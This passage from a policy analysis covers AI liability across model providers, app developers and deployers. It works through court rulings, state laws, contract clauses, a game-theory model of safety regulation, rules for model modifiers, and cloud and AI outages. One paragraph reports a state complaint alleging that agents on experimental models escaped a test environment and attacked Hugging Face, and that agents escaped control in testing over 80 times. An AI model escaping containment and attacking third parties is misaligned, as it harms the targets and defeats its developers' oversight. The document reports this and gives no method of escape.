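The most informative American ruling is *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), which comes from an early stage of a case that never reached trial. Megan Garcia sued Google and Character Technologies, the company behind the Character.AI companion app, after her 14-year-old son became attached to the app's chatbots and died by suicide. A judge in the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida let most of her claims go ahead. At that stage a court assumes that the plaintiff's allegations are true, so the judge decided which claims she could try to prove, not whether she was right.

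Character Technologies had trained its own model, so it was both model provider and application developer. Google was a supplier. Garcia alleged that engineers first built the underlying model at Google, that Google contributed technology to the app, and that its cloud service supplied chips the product could not have existed without.

Google replied that it had neither made nor distributed the app. The court applied Florida's rule on component makers, which offers two routes to liability:

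- The component is itself defective and causes the harm.
- The component's maker takes a substantial part in integrating it into the product, and the integration makes the product defective.

The court found that Google could be liable as a component maker because it had allegedly contributed its own technology to Character Technologies and was closely involved. Character Technologies' use of technology similar to what Google had published would not, on its own, have been enough to make Google liable.

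The court also allowed a claim that Google had knowingly helped Character Technologies cause harm. The claim requires actual knowledge and substantial help. To show knowledge, Garcia pointed to internal research in which Google employees had warned about the dangers of such models. On substantial help, the court contrasted Google's tailored service with Twitter's, which terrorists in an earlier Supreme Court case had used like everybody else.

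An ordinary model provider is in a different position from Google. It supplies the model itself, which is more clearly a component than computing power is, so the first route fits well if the model is defective. The second route and the claim of knowing help are much harder to establish, because the provider sells the same API to thousands of customers and usually has no part in designing their products. A provider that sends its own engineers to build a bank's assistant would be easier to hold liable.

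The judge declined to decide at that stage whether a chatbot's words count as speech protected by the US Constitution. The case focused on the app's design. The law firm Winston & Strawn quotes her finding that the harmful conversations were "only possible because of the alleged design defects" in the app.

JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* reported that the two companies agreed to settle the suit in January 2026 and that the court dismissed the case. In October, Character.AI declared bankruptcy (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*). When an application company may be unable to pay damages, a plaintiff has good reason to look for a richer defendant further up the supply chain.

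California's case against OpenAI involves no application developer. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed in November 2026, concerns a July attack on Hugging Face. Hundreds of agents running on OpenAI's experimental models got out of a test environment and attacked the site for about two and a half days. The state says OpenAI has admitted losing control of agents in testing more than 80 times.

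The state relies on California's law against unfair business practices and on public nuisance, an old doctrine about activities that endanger a whole community. It wants penalties and court orders that would make OpenAI's testing safer. If it wins, model providers will owe the public some care during development, but the ruling wouldn't settle whom the pharmacy's customer should sue.

Other cases involve companies closer to the user. Blycha and colleagues cite a Canadian tribunal's 2024 decision against Air Canada, which had argued that its website chatbot was responsible for its own statements. They also cite *Mobley v. Workday*, in which a federal court in California let a job applicant sue the vendor of screening software as an agent of the employers that used it. A vendor can therefore face a claim even when its customer made the final decision.

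### State laws in force

Several American states now have laws that name the companies they bind. In California, four took effect on 1 January 2026:

- SB 53 covers companies that train the most powerful models. The largest must publish a safety framework, and all must report critical safety incidents.
- AB 316 stops any defendant that "developed, modified, or used" an AI from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The defendant can still argue that somebody else in the chain was at fault.
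- SB 243 requires operators of companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who mention suicide, and lets injured users sue. It exempts bots used only for customer service, so it probably doesn't cover the pharmacy's assistant.
- AB 489 forbids developers and deployers to let an AI suggest that its advice comes from a licensed health professional. The pharmacy had better not call its assistant "Anna, your pharmacist".

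A watchdog group has already accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53, which OpenAI denies, according to Fortune's *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim* (2026).

Texas also has a law that applies to both developers and deployers. Among other things, it bans AI systems intended to encourage people to harm themselves. It wouldn't cover an unintentional error about a dose, and only the state's attorney general can enforce it.

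A law's exemptions can matter as much as the duties it imposes. *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* (McQue, 2026) reports that technology companies are trying to get states to write chatbot laws that exclude some of the companies' main products.

### What contracts change

Contracts can't take away the customer's claim under the EU directive, but they can determine which company ends up paying, mostly through three kinds of clause.

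An *indemnity* is a promise to cover another company's losses. OpenAI gives API customers one for intellectual property claims, but its exclusions include cases where the customer did not use safety features or used the output "in combination with products or services not provided by" OpenAI. Nearly every application combines output with such products or services, so a developer should ask how OpenAI interprets that exclusion before relying on the indemnity. Because the indemnity is limited to intellectual property claims, it does not cover physical harm, such as when an application's user takes too many tablets.

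A *liability cap* limits what one company can recover from another. Software contracts often set it at the fees paid over the previous twelve months. If the software firm pays $60,000 a year for its model and a faulty update leaves it with a $2 million claim, it can recover at most 3% of its loss from the provider.

The third kind of clause passes duties and costs down the chain. OpenAI's terms make the customer responsible for obeying the law in any medical use, and its standard agreement made developers cover third-party claims over their applications. A patient might therefore win a case against the provider, and the provider could then recover the money from a firm with ten employees. Under the EU directive, a small software company that makes a component for a larger company's product can agree with that company that it won't try to recover compensation from the component maker. That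 rule doesn't protect the pharmacy's software firm from its model provider, because the firm is buying the component from the provider.

### One wrong answer about a sleeping tablet

A customer writes to the pharmacy's AI assistant, "I took one at nine and I'm still awake, can I have another?" The leaflet limits the dose to one tablet a night. The assistant replies, "Yes, that's fine." The customer takes a second tablet, falls on the stairs and breaks a hip.

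Three faults combined. The provider had updated its model a week earlier, and the new version gave less weight to attached leaflets. The software firm's filter was meant to catch wrong doses, but it only compared numbers, and the reply contained none. The firm also did not hold the question for a pharmacist.

**In the EU**, assuming the new directive applies, the customer would probably claim first against the pharmacy, whose name is on the website. National law on contracts and negligence would decide that claim. If the assistant carries the pharmacy's brand, the pharmacy might also count as its manufacturer under the directive. The customer could also claim against the software firm as the maker of a defective product and the model provider as the maker of a defective component. The provider would argue that the application's design was to blame, since the firm had left out the pharmacist.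 The customer would reply that a model that ignores the leaflet it was given is defective however the firm uses it.

The AI Act would add little. It requires the assistant to disclose that it is an AI, and we assume the assistant did so. If the assistant counts as a medical device, the duties to manage risks and provide human oversight will not apply until August 2028.

**In Florida**, the customer could sue the pharmacy for negligence. The customer could also sue the software firm over a defective product if the court treats the assistant as a product, as the Garcia court did. The claim against the model provider would depend mainly on whether the model was defective, because a provider that only sold access took no part in designing the assistant.

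The customer could recover very different amounts in Florida and under the EU directive. Suppose the harm comes to 400,000 dollars or euros, and a court puts 50% of the fault on the software firm, 30% on the pharmacy, 10% on the provider and 10% on the customer. Florida generally makes each defendant pay only its own share, so the customer gets 360,000 if all three pay. If the software firm is bankrupt and uninsured, the customer gets only 160,000. Under the EU directive, a provider that is liable at all may have to pay the whole 360,000, even though it bears only 10% of the fault, and then try to recover the rest from the others.

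None of this ensures that the claim reaches the company that can correct the fault:

| Fault | Who can correct it | What the others can do |
|---|---|---|
| The updated model neglects leaflets | Model provider | The firm can test each version and switch models; the pharmacy can turn the assistant off |
| The filter checks only numbers | Software firm | The pharmacy can read more chats; the provider can't see the filter |
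| No pharmacist reviews the reply | Software firm and pharmacy together | The provider can require review in its usage policy |

The pharmacy is the easiest company to sue, but it cannot correct the model or the filter. The provider can correct the model for all of its customers at once, but a claim against it is the least certain to succeed, and the contract usually favors the provider.

Proposals to close this gap differ in how far up the chain they place responsibility. BSA's *Effective Accountability Along the AI Value Chain* argues that each company's duties should match what it knows and can control. BSA represents software companies, and this principle suits those that don't want to be responsible for how customers use their products. But it would also make the model provider responsible for the careless update. Reed and colleagues would keep the main responsibility with the organisation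 that uses the AI, here the pharmacy. Regulators would also hold companies further up the chain accountable according to what each contributed, knew and could have prevented.

In *Regulating AI Agents*, Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) doubt that duties to share information are enough when responsibility is split among many companies, and they argue that agents make the problem worse. The broken hip example supports their doubt. Even if the provider had described its update accurately and the firm had documented its filter, neither document would have mentioned a wrong answer with no number in it.

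## Does regulating only one layer make applications safer?

A lawmaker who wants to prevent another wrong answer about sleeping tablets could regulate AI pharmacy assistants but not the companies that train the models. The rule could be quite specific, because the pharmacy and its software firm know what the product is for. But the model provider may do less safety work once it knows that the pharmacy or its software firm has to make up the difference.

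*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models this worry as a mathematical game between two companies. The Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences published the study in July 2026 (Yildirim, 2026, *Weak AI Regulation Is Worse Than No Regulation, Researchers Claim*).

### A game with two companies

First, a regulator announces minimum safety levels. The model provider then decides how much to invest, the application developer decides how much to add, and the two share the revenue from the finished product. If either company walks away, both get nothing.

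The simplest version of the game leaves out everything except safety:

- β₀ is the model's safety when the provider hands it over.
- β₁ is the finished product's safety. The developer can add to β₀ but can't reduce it.
- r is the revenue that each unit of safety brings in, and δ is the provider's share of it.
- c₀ and c₁ set how expensive safety work is for the provider and the developer.
- θ_G and θ_D are the legal minimums, or floors, for the provider (the "generalist") and the developer (the "domain specialist").

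Each company wants the largest profit:

- Provider: δrβ₁ − c₀β₀²
- Developer: (1 − δ)rβ₁ − c₁(β₁ − β₀)²

Because of the squares, each further improvement costs more than the last.

Suppose r, c₀ and c₁ all equal 1 and the companies split the revenue evenly. With no rule, the provider does best by investing 0.25, and the developer does best by adding 0.25 whatever the provider has done. The product reaches a safety level of 0.5, and each company earns 0.1875.

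Now the regulator sets a safety floor of 0.4 for the developer only, which is below the product's current level. If the provider invests nothing, the developer will reach 0.4 on its own, because it still makes a small profit. The provider loses 0.05 in revenue but saves 0.0625 in costs, so it stops investing. The product's safety falls from 0.5 to 0.4, even though the developer invests more than before.

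Without the rule, the same trick would fail because the developer would add only its usual 0.25, and the provider would lose half its revenue.

The table applies the same formulas to other rules.

| Rule | Provider invests | Developer adds | Product's safety | Provider's profit | Developer's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Floor of 0.4 for the developer | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
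| Floor of 0.4 for the provider | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.65 | 0.17 | 0.26 |
| Floor of 1 for the developer | 0.29 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.41 | 0 |
| Floors of 0.5 for the provider and 1 for the developer | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

A strict rule for the application developer alone makes the product safe, but the model provider then invests just enough to keep the developer from leaving the deal and takes all the profit. Adding a minimum requirement for the provider keeps the product equally safe and splits the cost evenly, so both companies earn more than they would with no rules.

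They can't reach that result by agreement. The developer could promise to add 0.5, but once the provider has invested its own 0.5, the developer earns more by adding only 0.25. The provider foresees this and invests less from the start. Laufer and colleagues call the pair of floors a *commitment device*, because it forces each company to keep a promise that it would otherwise break. They suggest that this may be why some companies openly ask for regulation. (A large company may also like rules that weigh more heavily on its smaller rivals.)

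### How far the result reaches

"Weak" here means a floor at or below the safety level that the companies would reach anyway. In the example, a floor for the developer lowers safety only if it falls between 0.375 and 0.5. Lower floors change nothing, and higher ones raise safety. The headline claim that weak regulation is worse than none is therefore too broad. Still, lawmakers often write existing good practice into law, and a floor set that way could fall in the harmful range.

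The size of the effect depends on how the companies split revenue. If the provider gets only 20%, the harmful range starts at 0.45 and safety falls by at most a tenth, compared with a quarter under an even split. A software firm that pays a modest amount for its model is closer to the 20% case.

Laufer and colleagues also studied a fuller version in which the companies invest in both safety and performance. They proved that some weak safety minimum for the developer backfires whenever costs rise with the square of the investment and both companies would have invested in both without a rule. This holds even if the companies can renegotiate their shares after seeing the rule. Many of these games also have rules that benefit both companies, but not necessarily all do. If safety work makes performance much cheaper, the market may already reward enough of both.

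The paper contains no data on real companies. In *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?*, published by Fast Company Middle East, Laufer writes that the game doesn't measure any existing law. How well the game's results apply to actual AI products depends on several assumptions.

A minimum safety standard can make applications less safe only if customers pay for safety. If they don't, companies invest nothing in safety without a rule, so a standard can't reduce it. Pharmacies, for example, would pay to avoid frequent wrong doses, but they might not notice a rare error.

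**The game assumes the developer can replace what the provider leaves out**, because it puts both companies' work on a single scale. In practice, a filter that compares numbers can't replace a model that reads the leaflet properly. Laufer similarly says that a company building software for doctors can't easily find weaknesses it inherited from the model. This could make the real effect smaller, because the provider can't cut back without ruining the product, or larger, because the developer may pass its inspection without noticing what is missing.

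Fine-tuning can make a model less safe, as the experiments described earlier show, but Laufer and colleagues assume that the developer never does this. They acknowledge the problem in a footnote and leave it for later work. This risk is a strong reason to keep some duties downstream.

The game has one provider dealing with one developer, which is probably its biggest difference from the market. A real provider sells the same model to thousands of applications, so a rule for pharmacies affects very little of its revenue, and it would lose customers everywhere else if it made the model less safe. A rule that covers all applications is closer to the game. Laufer and colleagues include an illustration in which three fields are subject to the same floor and safety falls in all three, but they leave competition between companies to future research.

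The result is best read as a reason to check how the provider will respond to a rule. It isn't evidence that any particular rule for applications has made them more dangerous.

### What the company closest to the user knows

The usual argument for regulating applications is about knowledge. *Mapping AI Policy* (2026), a primer from the Institute for Law & AI, advises policymakers to identify the harm precisely and then the actor best placed to prevent it. *Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation* (2025) recommends that rules target uses and their effects rather than the technical details of AI systems, but also that they cover the whole chain of risk behind each use.

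This argument is strong for the pharmacy because the provider can't foresee every use of its model. A rule requiring a pharmacist to approve advice about doses makes sense only for companies that can put a pharmacist on duty.

BSA, the software trade group, uses the same point to support its principle that a company's duties should match its knowledge and control. It cites privacy law as a precedent, which treats a company that decides how to use personal data differently from one that processes the data for that company.

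BSA's paper gives most of the work to deployers, though. It says the deployer is generally best placed to understand the use, check that it matches the intended one, arrange human oversight, review outputs, receive complaints and watch for real-world problems. The developer of a general-purpose model can describe issues with the model's design and training. This division favours BSA's members, because deployers are often banks, hospitals and shops that buy software from the kind of company BSA represents. A test based on who can fix a fault at the lowest total cost would give more of the work to model developers.

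Laufer objects to the search for a single best-placed company. He compares this approach to a food safety law that requires restaurants to inspect every ingredient but does not regulate their suppliers. Each restaurant knows its own dishes, but the suppliers may relax their quality controls because they expect the restaurants to catch bad ingredients.

### Three ways to deal with modified models

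A law that covers only model providers has the opposite problem, because a customer can undo the provider's safety controls. Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025), of the Centre for the Governance of AI, start from this problem in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*. They assume that governments will regulate the providers of leading models, and ask what to do about everyone who fine-tunes or otherwise modifies those models. The paper does not cover companies that use a model as it comes.

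Many developers modify existing models. In early 2025 the Hugging Face site reportedly hosted more than 900,000 models, many of them apparently altered versions of others. Modifying a model is also cheap. Williams and colleagues cite research on techniques that improve a finished model. Most of these techniques raised test scores more than a fivefold increase in training computation would, and fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

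A regulator could directly require those who modify models to register, test the altered model or report incidents. It could then act against a harmful modification without waiting for the provider to do so. But it would have to supervise thousands of small firms. Some would ignore the rules or leave the market, and many can't see enough of the original model to judge what they have changed.

The law could require providers to limit risky modification of their models. Providers could screen customers, restrict what they may train on, monitor the results and leave a margin in their safety assessments for later improvements. Many providers already do some of this, and regulators would have far fewer companies to supervise. However, a cautious provider might ban useful modifications or store everybody's conversations. The controls also largely fail once somebody has downloaded the weights. And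 if the law bound only the original provider, that company could set up a subsidiary to do the forbidden training.

Governments can issue voluntary guidance quickly and test it before making anything compulsory, and courts can use it to decide what counts as reasonable care. But small firms with little money are the least likely to follow it. Williams and colleagues put clearer rules on negligence in the same category. These rules would bind everyone, but they take effect only after someone has suffered harm and can prove who caused it.

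Williams and colleagues recommend that governments start with guidance and, whenever they regulate providers, include duties to limit risky modification. They recommend adding direct duties on modifiers later if harm from modified models justifies it. They concede that confirmed cases of such harm are "surprisingly scarce", partly because it is hard to trace a harm to a particular modification.

Under the test sketched for that later stage, a firm would have duties only if the original model was already regulated and the firm either had knowingly and significantly altered the model's safeguards or had other reasons to think its change could create an unacceptable risk. It would then have to register and show that the risk was acceptable or under control.

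The test would probably not cover the pharmacy's software firm. The firm fine-tunes a model on 2,000 polite chats with pharmacists, doesn't intend to weaken its safeguards and receives no warning. If the training makes the model refuse harmful requests less often, the firm doesn't know, so neither condition applies. The test is aimed at serious risks from the most capable models, where it makes sense to focus on people who remove safeguards on purpose. It does little about accidental damage in ordinary products. Requiring providers to test tuned models would help more with that, at least when they host the training.

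### Generic drugs and modified aircraft

Other industries already regulate companies that copy or alter somebody else's product. Williams and colleagues compare AI with several of them.

A company that makes a generic drug, a copy of a brand-name medicine, must show regulators that its version is equivalent. In the United States, the copy must have the same active ingredient, form and strength, among other things. The maker of an approved drug also needs permission to make major changes, but in the EU and the UK it only has to notify the regulator of minor ones. By analogy, a firm that fine-tunes a model might have to show that the new version meets the same safety benchmarks as the old one.

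A company that wants to alter a certified aircraft needs a *supplemental type certificate*. If it designs new wing tips to save fuel, it must test how they affect the whole aircraft, because a well-made part can still make a plane harder to fly. A very extensive change may need to be certified as a new design.

The aircraft comparison fits AI applications better. The forty-word cap in the pharmacy's assistant was sound on its own but removed a warning when combined with the other components, and a test of the whole product might catch that. Equivalence is harder to apply to AI models than to tablets. Regulators know how to measure a tablet's strength, but two models with the same benchmark score can behave very differently in Portuguese.

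Both comparisons also rely on regulators approving the original drug or aircraft before anyone sells it, which provides an official standard for judging the altered version. AI mostly lacks this step. An aircraft's certified design also stays the same while someone modifies it, whereas a provider may change a hosted model while applications are using it. After such an update, it isn't obvious whether the provider should repeat the tests or whether each of the thousands of firms whose products are affected should do so.

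Williams and colleagues also describe suppliers' duties. Under EU law, companies that sell certain chemicals that can be used to make bombs must check that the buyer has a legitimate purpose and report suspicious purchases. American makers of food additives must tell food producers how to use them safely. Neither rule relieves the buyer of its own duties.

### How cloud customers handled their share

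Cloud companies have long divided safety work with their customers. Under Amazon's *shared responsibility model*, AWS is responsible for security "of" the cloud, meaning the buildings, the machines and the software that runs them. The customer is responsible for security "in" the cloud, which includes its passwords, access settings and own programs. This is close to BSA's principle, since each side looks after what it controls.

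Some customers with ample money and security staff have failed at their part. In 2019 an attacker got past a firewall that the bank Capital One had misconfigured on AWS, and copied data on about 106 million people. A US banking regulator fined the bank $80 million. In 2024 criminals used stolen passwords to enter customers' accounts at Snowflake, a company that stores and analyses data for other businesses. Mandiant, a security firm that investigated, counted about 165 organisations that might have lost data. The accounts the criminals entered did not require a second login step, which Snowflake offered but left customers to switch on.

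Such cases can't show how often customers fail, because nobody reports on the ones who chose the right settings. The research firm Gartner predicted in 2019 that 99% of cloud security failures through 2025 would be the customer's fault, but that forecast takes the division of responsibility for granted. If the contract makes the customer responsible for turning on the second login step, every break-in that happens with it off counts as the customer's fault, even when the host could have turned it on for everybody.

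Hosts have since done more of this themselves. Since April 2023, AWS has blocked public access to new storage areas unless the customer deliberately allows it. After the break-ins, Snowflake made the second login step the default for new accounts. These changes protect customers who never look at their settings, which guidance could not do. But the host still can't tell which of a bank's files the public is supposed to see, so the bank needs duties of its own.

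Snowflake made its extra login step optional, which is roughly what Laufer and colleagues' game predicts for a supplier whose customers carry the responsibility. This doesn't prove that Snowflake was saving money at its customers' expense, since many customers dislike extra login steps and may have wanted the choice.

Dividing safety work between companies will be harder for AI than for passwords. One company controls a password setting, and an investigator can see whether it was on or off. The wrong answer about the second sleeping tablet came from an update, a filter and the lack of a pharmacist, and different companies were responsible for each. Safe defaults could still help with part of the problem. A provider could turn on the same web search and extra checks for API customers as in its own app, and let developers turn them off when they have a reason to.

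## Do outages show that many applications fail together?

Cloud companies also provide the best evidence of what happens when thousands of firms depend on a supplier that stops working. Engineers call such a supplier a *single point of failure*, because everything that depends on it stops too. In a *common-cause failure*, several systems fail at once because they share a component or a flaw, which can surprise customers who thought their systems were separate. In the autumn of 2025, two large cloud failures within a month of each other both took down AI services.

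### Two cloud failures in one autumn

The AWS failure lasted about fourteen and a half hours, from 11:48 p.m. Pacific time on 19 October 2025 to 2:20 p.m. the next day. It started in Northern Virginia with DynamoDB, a database that many other AWS services use. Programs find DynamoDB by looking up its address in DNS, the internet's address book. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* explains how the address disappeared:

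1. One program regularly writes a plan listing the machines that should receive DynamoDB's traffic. Three copies of a second program put the plans into effect, so that the work continues if one copy fails.
2. One copy was running unusually slowly. It had checked that its plan was newer than the one in force, but by the time it applied the plan this was no longer true, and it overwrote a newer plan with an old one.
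3. Another copy, which was clearing out old plans, deleted the one that had just gone into effect.
4. DynamoDB's address was now blank. The software couldn't repair it, so engineers had to.

AWS restored the address in under three hours, but the side effects lasted most of the day. While DynamoDB was unreachable, the system that starts new virtual servers lost contact with the physical machines it manages. It then tried to re-register them all but fell so far behind that registrations expired before it could finish them. AWS had no established procedure for this.

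Some customers outside Virginia had trouble too. Users of Redshift, AWS's data-analysis service, couldn't run certain queries anywhere in the world for about an hour and a half, because Redshift looked up their user groups in Virginia. The AI search engine Perplexity also went down, and its chief executive blamed AWS. Engineers then argued about whether to spread systems over several regions or leave the public cloud (InfoQ, 2025).

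Cloudflare's network failed on 18 November 2025. The company sits between websites and their visitors, where it speeds up pages and blocks attacks. One of its filters scores how likely each request is to come from a bot, using a file of traits that Cloudflare updates across its network every few minutes. According to Cloudflare (2025), a change to a database's permissions filled this file with duplicate entries. The filter used about 60 traits and had room for 200. The new file exceeded that limit and crashed the software that handles traffic.

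The outage began at 11:20 UTC. Most traffic had recovered by 14:30, and everything was normal by 17:06. ThousandEyes (2025), a network monitoring company, found that the network connections still worked and that the errors came when the filter tried to evaluate a request. *Post-Mortem*, an account of the incident written for software developers, lists ChatGPT among the services that became inaccessible. Claude's website also had problems. The models were probably running normally, but people couldn't reach them through the website.

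A safety control caused the Cloudflare outage. Cloudflare updates its filter quickly and everywhere because attackers change tactics quickly, so the bad file also spread quickly. Model providers face the same tradeoff with their classifiers, because being able to protect every application from a new jailbreak within hours also means that a faulty update can break them all in that time.

### Outages at the model providers

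In June 2025, a routine operating-system update disconnected many of OpenAI's servers from the network, and ChatGPT and the API had problems for more than ten hours. Any application that depended on the API and had no backup was disrupted at the same time, even if its developer had done everything else well.

But an outage at a provider doesn't always affect other companies' applications. ChatGPT had elevated error rates for 4 hours and 24 minutes on 25 November 2026, according to IsAIDownNow's *ChatGPT problems on 25 November 2026* (2026). The small tracking site lists only OpenAI's own products as affected: ChatGPT conversations, ChatGPT Work and the web version of its coding agent, Codex. It rated the incident no worse than "some users report problems". So even if the pharmacy's assistant ran on an OpenAI model, a ChatGPT outage wouldn't necessarily have taken it down.

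### What happened on 3 September 2026

Claude, ChatGPT and Grok all had outages on the morning of 3 September. *Widespread AI outage underway* (Walker, 2026) notes that outages are common but that it is unusual for all three to go down at once.

| Service | Start (Pacific time) | Recovery | Duration | Company's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 6:23 a.m. | 9:16 a.m. | 2 h 53 min | An "infrastructure issue" |
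| Grok | 6:30 a.m. | About 10:05 a.m. | About 3 h 35 min | An outage at its Memphis data centre |
| ChatGPT and Codex | 7:43 a.m. | 8:17 a.m., then more errors | 34 min for the first fault | A "routing error" |

The times come mainly from Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) and ITPro's *Outages at OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI should be a wake-up call*. ITPro puts the end of OpenAI's second batch of errors at 9:15, but Engadget's *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'* (2026) puts it at 9:55.

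Ticong (2026), in *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages*, calculated that ChatGPT, Claude and Grok were all affected at once for 93 minutes. That figure runs from the start of OpenAI's fault to Claude's recovery and assumes ChatGPT was affected throughout. If OpenAI's first fix worked, the three were down together for 34 minutes, plus any part of the second batch that fell before 9:16. Some users also reported trouble with Gemini, but CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages* found no matching incident in Google's cloud service history.

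People first suspected a shared cloud or network supplier, but AWS, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud had reported no downtime, and Cloudflare told ITPro that its services were operating normally. SpaceXAI then apologised to Grok's users and to its "impacted compute partners", without naming them. Anthropic rents a lot of computing capacity from SpaceX in Memphis.

A shared cause for Claude and Grok is plausible because their problems began seven minutes apart, both companies pointed to infrastructure, and SpaceXAI confirmed that its customers were affected. But no company has confirmed the link, and Anthropic hasn't said which infrastructure failed. The two models may also run in different buildings. Constantin (2026), in *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic*, reports that SpaceX rented out Colossus 1 after delays and mismatched chips made it hard to connect to the company's other data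 centres for work on Grok.

The case for including ChatGPT is much weaker. OpenAI's fault started 80 minutes after Claude's, and the company gave a different explanation. Some people on X suggested that users who had lost Claude and Grok rushed to ChatGPT and overloaded it. That could have happened, since extra traffic can expose an existing fault, but nobody has published traffic figures that would show it.

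The outages probably affected applications built on these models less than the headlines suggested. Anthropic and SpaceXAI each listed their own API among the affected products, but the OpenAI notices that reporters quoted covered ChatGPT and Codex, not the API. A developer who switched from Claude's API to OpenAI's at 6:30 may have had no trouble. The pharmacy's software firm might not have needed to switch, because it rents its model through a cloud platform. If that platform runs Claude on its own computers, as Bedrock does, a fault in Memphis wouldn't necessarily affect it.

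### Anthropic's lease in Memphis

Anthropic announced in May 2026 that it would rent all the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 1 data centre, which has more than 220,000 specialised chips. The deal soon grew to cover access across Colossus and Colossus II for $1.25 billion a month, according to SpaceX's prospectus (quoted in Willison, 2026). By October, according to *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), Anthropic had agreed to spend up to $120.5 billion over terms extending into 2029, or about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX has delivered everything.

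Either company can end the agreements on 90 days' notice, which can be given from January 2027 for one agreement and from March for the other. Anthropic could lose the capacity under the first by early April and under the second by the end of May. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) points out that the replacement capacity arrives later than this. SpaceX, one of Anthropic's largest suppliers, also competes with it through Grok and would gain customers if Claude became unreliable. But SpaceX earns a great deal from the lease, which gives it a good reason to keep the machines running.

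The investment research firm PitchBook (2026) estimated that an emergency move would cost Anthropic $3 billion to $5 billion. This is probably too low now, because PitchBook based it on the June terms, when the monthly payment was less than half of what it is due to become.

Anthropic also uses infrastructure from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and Forlini (2026) reports in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* that it plans to set up its own data centres. Because Anthropic has several suppliers, losing one should slow Claude down or affect some models rather than stop everything. On 3 September, the trouble affected at least Mythos 5.1, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.

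Customers can't work any of this out from the API. A firm that used Claude with Grok as its backup would have had separate contracts for the two services, but both may have run in the same data centre. Charlie Dai of the research firm Forrester told ITPro that without a clearly established cause, businesses can't accurately assess how concentrated their dependencies are or how likely a repeat is. The three AI companies each gave customers little more than a phrase to explain the 3 September outages. Cloud companies are more open about causes. AWS promises to publish an account of the causes after any failure with broad and significant impact on customers, and to keep it online for at least five years.

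### How much a shared cause matters

Suppose two model providers each work 99.5% of the time, so each is down for 43.8 hours a year. If their failures are independent, both are down at once for 0.005 × 0.005 of the year, or about 13 minutes.

Now suppose that a tenth of each provider's downtime has a cause that takes down both. The joint downtime is

βu + ((1 − β)u)²

where u is the share of time each provider is down and β is the fraction of that downtime with a shared cause. The first part is the shared failures, and the second is the remaining failures that happen to overlap. With u = 0.005 and β = 0.1, the shared failures come to 4.4 hours a year and the coincidences to about 11 minutes. The application is without either provider for about 4.6 hours, 21 times as long as before.

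| Share of downtime with a shared cause | Two providers both down, per year | Three providers all down, per year |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 13 minutes | 4 seconds |
| 1% | 39 minutes | 26 minutes |
| 10% | 4.6 hours | 4.4 hours |
| 50% | 22 hours | 22 hours |

The last column assumes that the shared cause takes down all three providers. Even when a tenth of the downtime is shared, adding a second provider cuts it from 43.8 hours to 4.6. A third hardly helps unless it avoids whatever the first two have in common. A developer would do better to find out where its backup runs than to add a third provider.

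The true value of β for AI providers is unknown, because they publish so little about causes. The same assumptions do give a rough idea of how surprising 3 September was. Suppose each outage lasts two hours, which means about 22 a year for each provider:

- Two independent providers would overlap about once every four and a half years, for an hour on average.
- All three would be down together about once in 600 years.
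- If all outages fell within a 50-hour working week, when traffic is heavy and engineers are making changes, all three would overlap about once in 50 years.

If the Memphis outage hit both Claude and Grok, the only coincidence is that ChatGPT also failed during the 2 hours and 46 minutes when both were down. The chance of that is about 1%, or 4% if outages fall in working hours. That is unlikely on any given morning, but people only calculate the chance after such an overlap has happened. These estimates depend heavily on the assumed uptime. If each provider had twice as many outages, triple overlaps would be eight times as common. Even so, coincidence is a believable explanation for ChatGPT's outage but a poor one for all three failures together.

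### How failover works, and when it doesn't

*Failover* means switching automatically to a second provider or model when the first doesn't respond. In a typical arrangement:

1. The developer's server sends a request to the first provider and starts a timer.
2. If it gets an error, or no answer within perhaps 20 seconds, it tries again.
3. After several failures in a row, it rewrites requests into the second provider's format and sends them there.
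4. It keeps sending an occasional test request to the first provider, and switches back when these succeed.

A router can do this for the developer, but somebody has to set it up in advance, and many companies that pay two providers haven't. In some of them, the marketing team may use one provider and the engineers the other. Ticong suggests taking the main model out of a workflow to test whether staff can finish the same task without requesting new access or rebuilding their prompts.

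A dispute with a provider can be another reason to use more than one. In June 2026, after its dispute with Anthropic, the US Department of War announced that it would no longer be "single-threaded to one AI provider" (Fortune, 2026).

Even well-built failover has trouble when many customers switch providers at once. If API traffic followed Menlo Ventures' spending shares and a third of Anthropic's traffic moved to OpenAI, the load on OpenAI's API would rise by about 60% within minutes. OpenAI's total computing load would rise by less, because it also serves ChatGPT, and it may be able to shift capacity. But it could well limit each customer's requests, and a firm that has only used OpenAI as a backup would probably have a low limit.

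Both cloud failures involved such a surge. After Cloudflare replaced the bad file, a backlog of login attempts overwhelmed its control panel, and users' retries made the delay worse. AWS had to restrict requests for new servers for hours so that its systems could catch up.

Automatic switching can also make an outage worse. AWS regularly tests the machines that distribute traffic and takes unhealthy ones out of service. During the October failure, the tests gave wrong results because newly started servers did not yet have their network settings. The system then switched away from working equipment, which left some applications with too little capacity. Engineers stopped the errors by turning off automatic failover.

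AWS's support centre moved to another region as planned, but it locked out legitimate customers because a system that supplied account information was returning invalid answers. AWS had designed the centre to ignore that system if requests to it failed, but not if it returned wrong information. Failover between AI models has the same weakness, because a timer detects a model that doesn't answer but not one that answers and no longer follows the leaflet.

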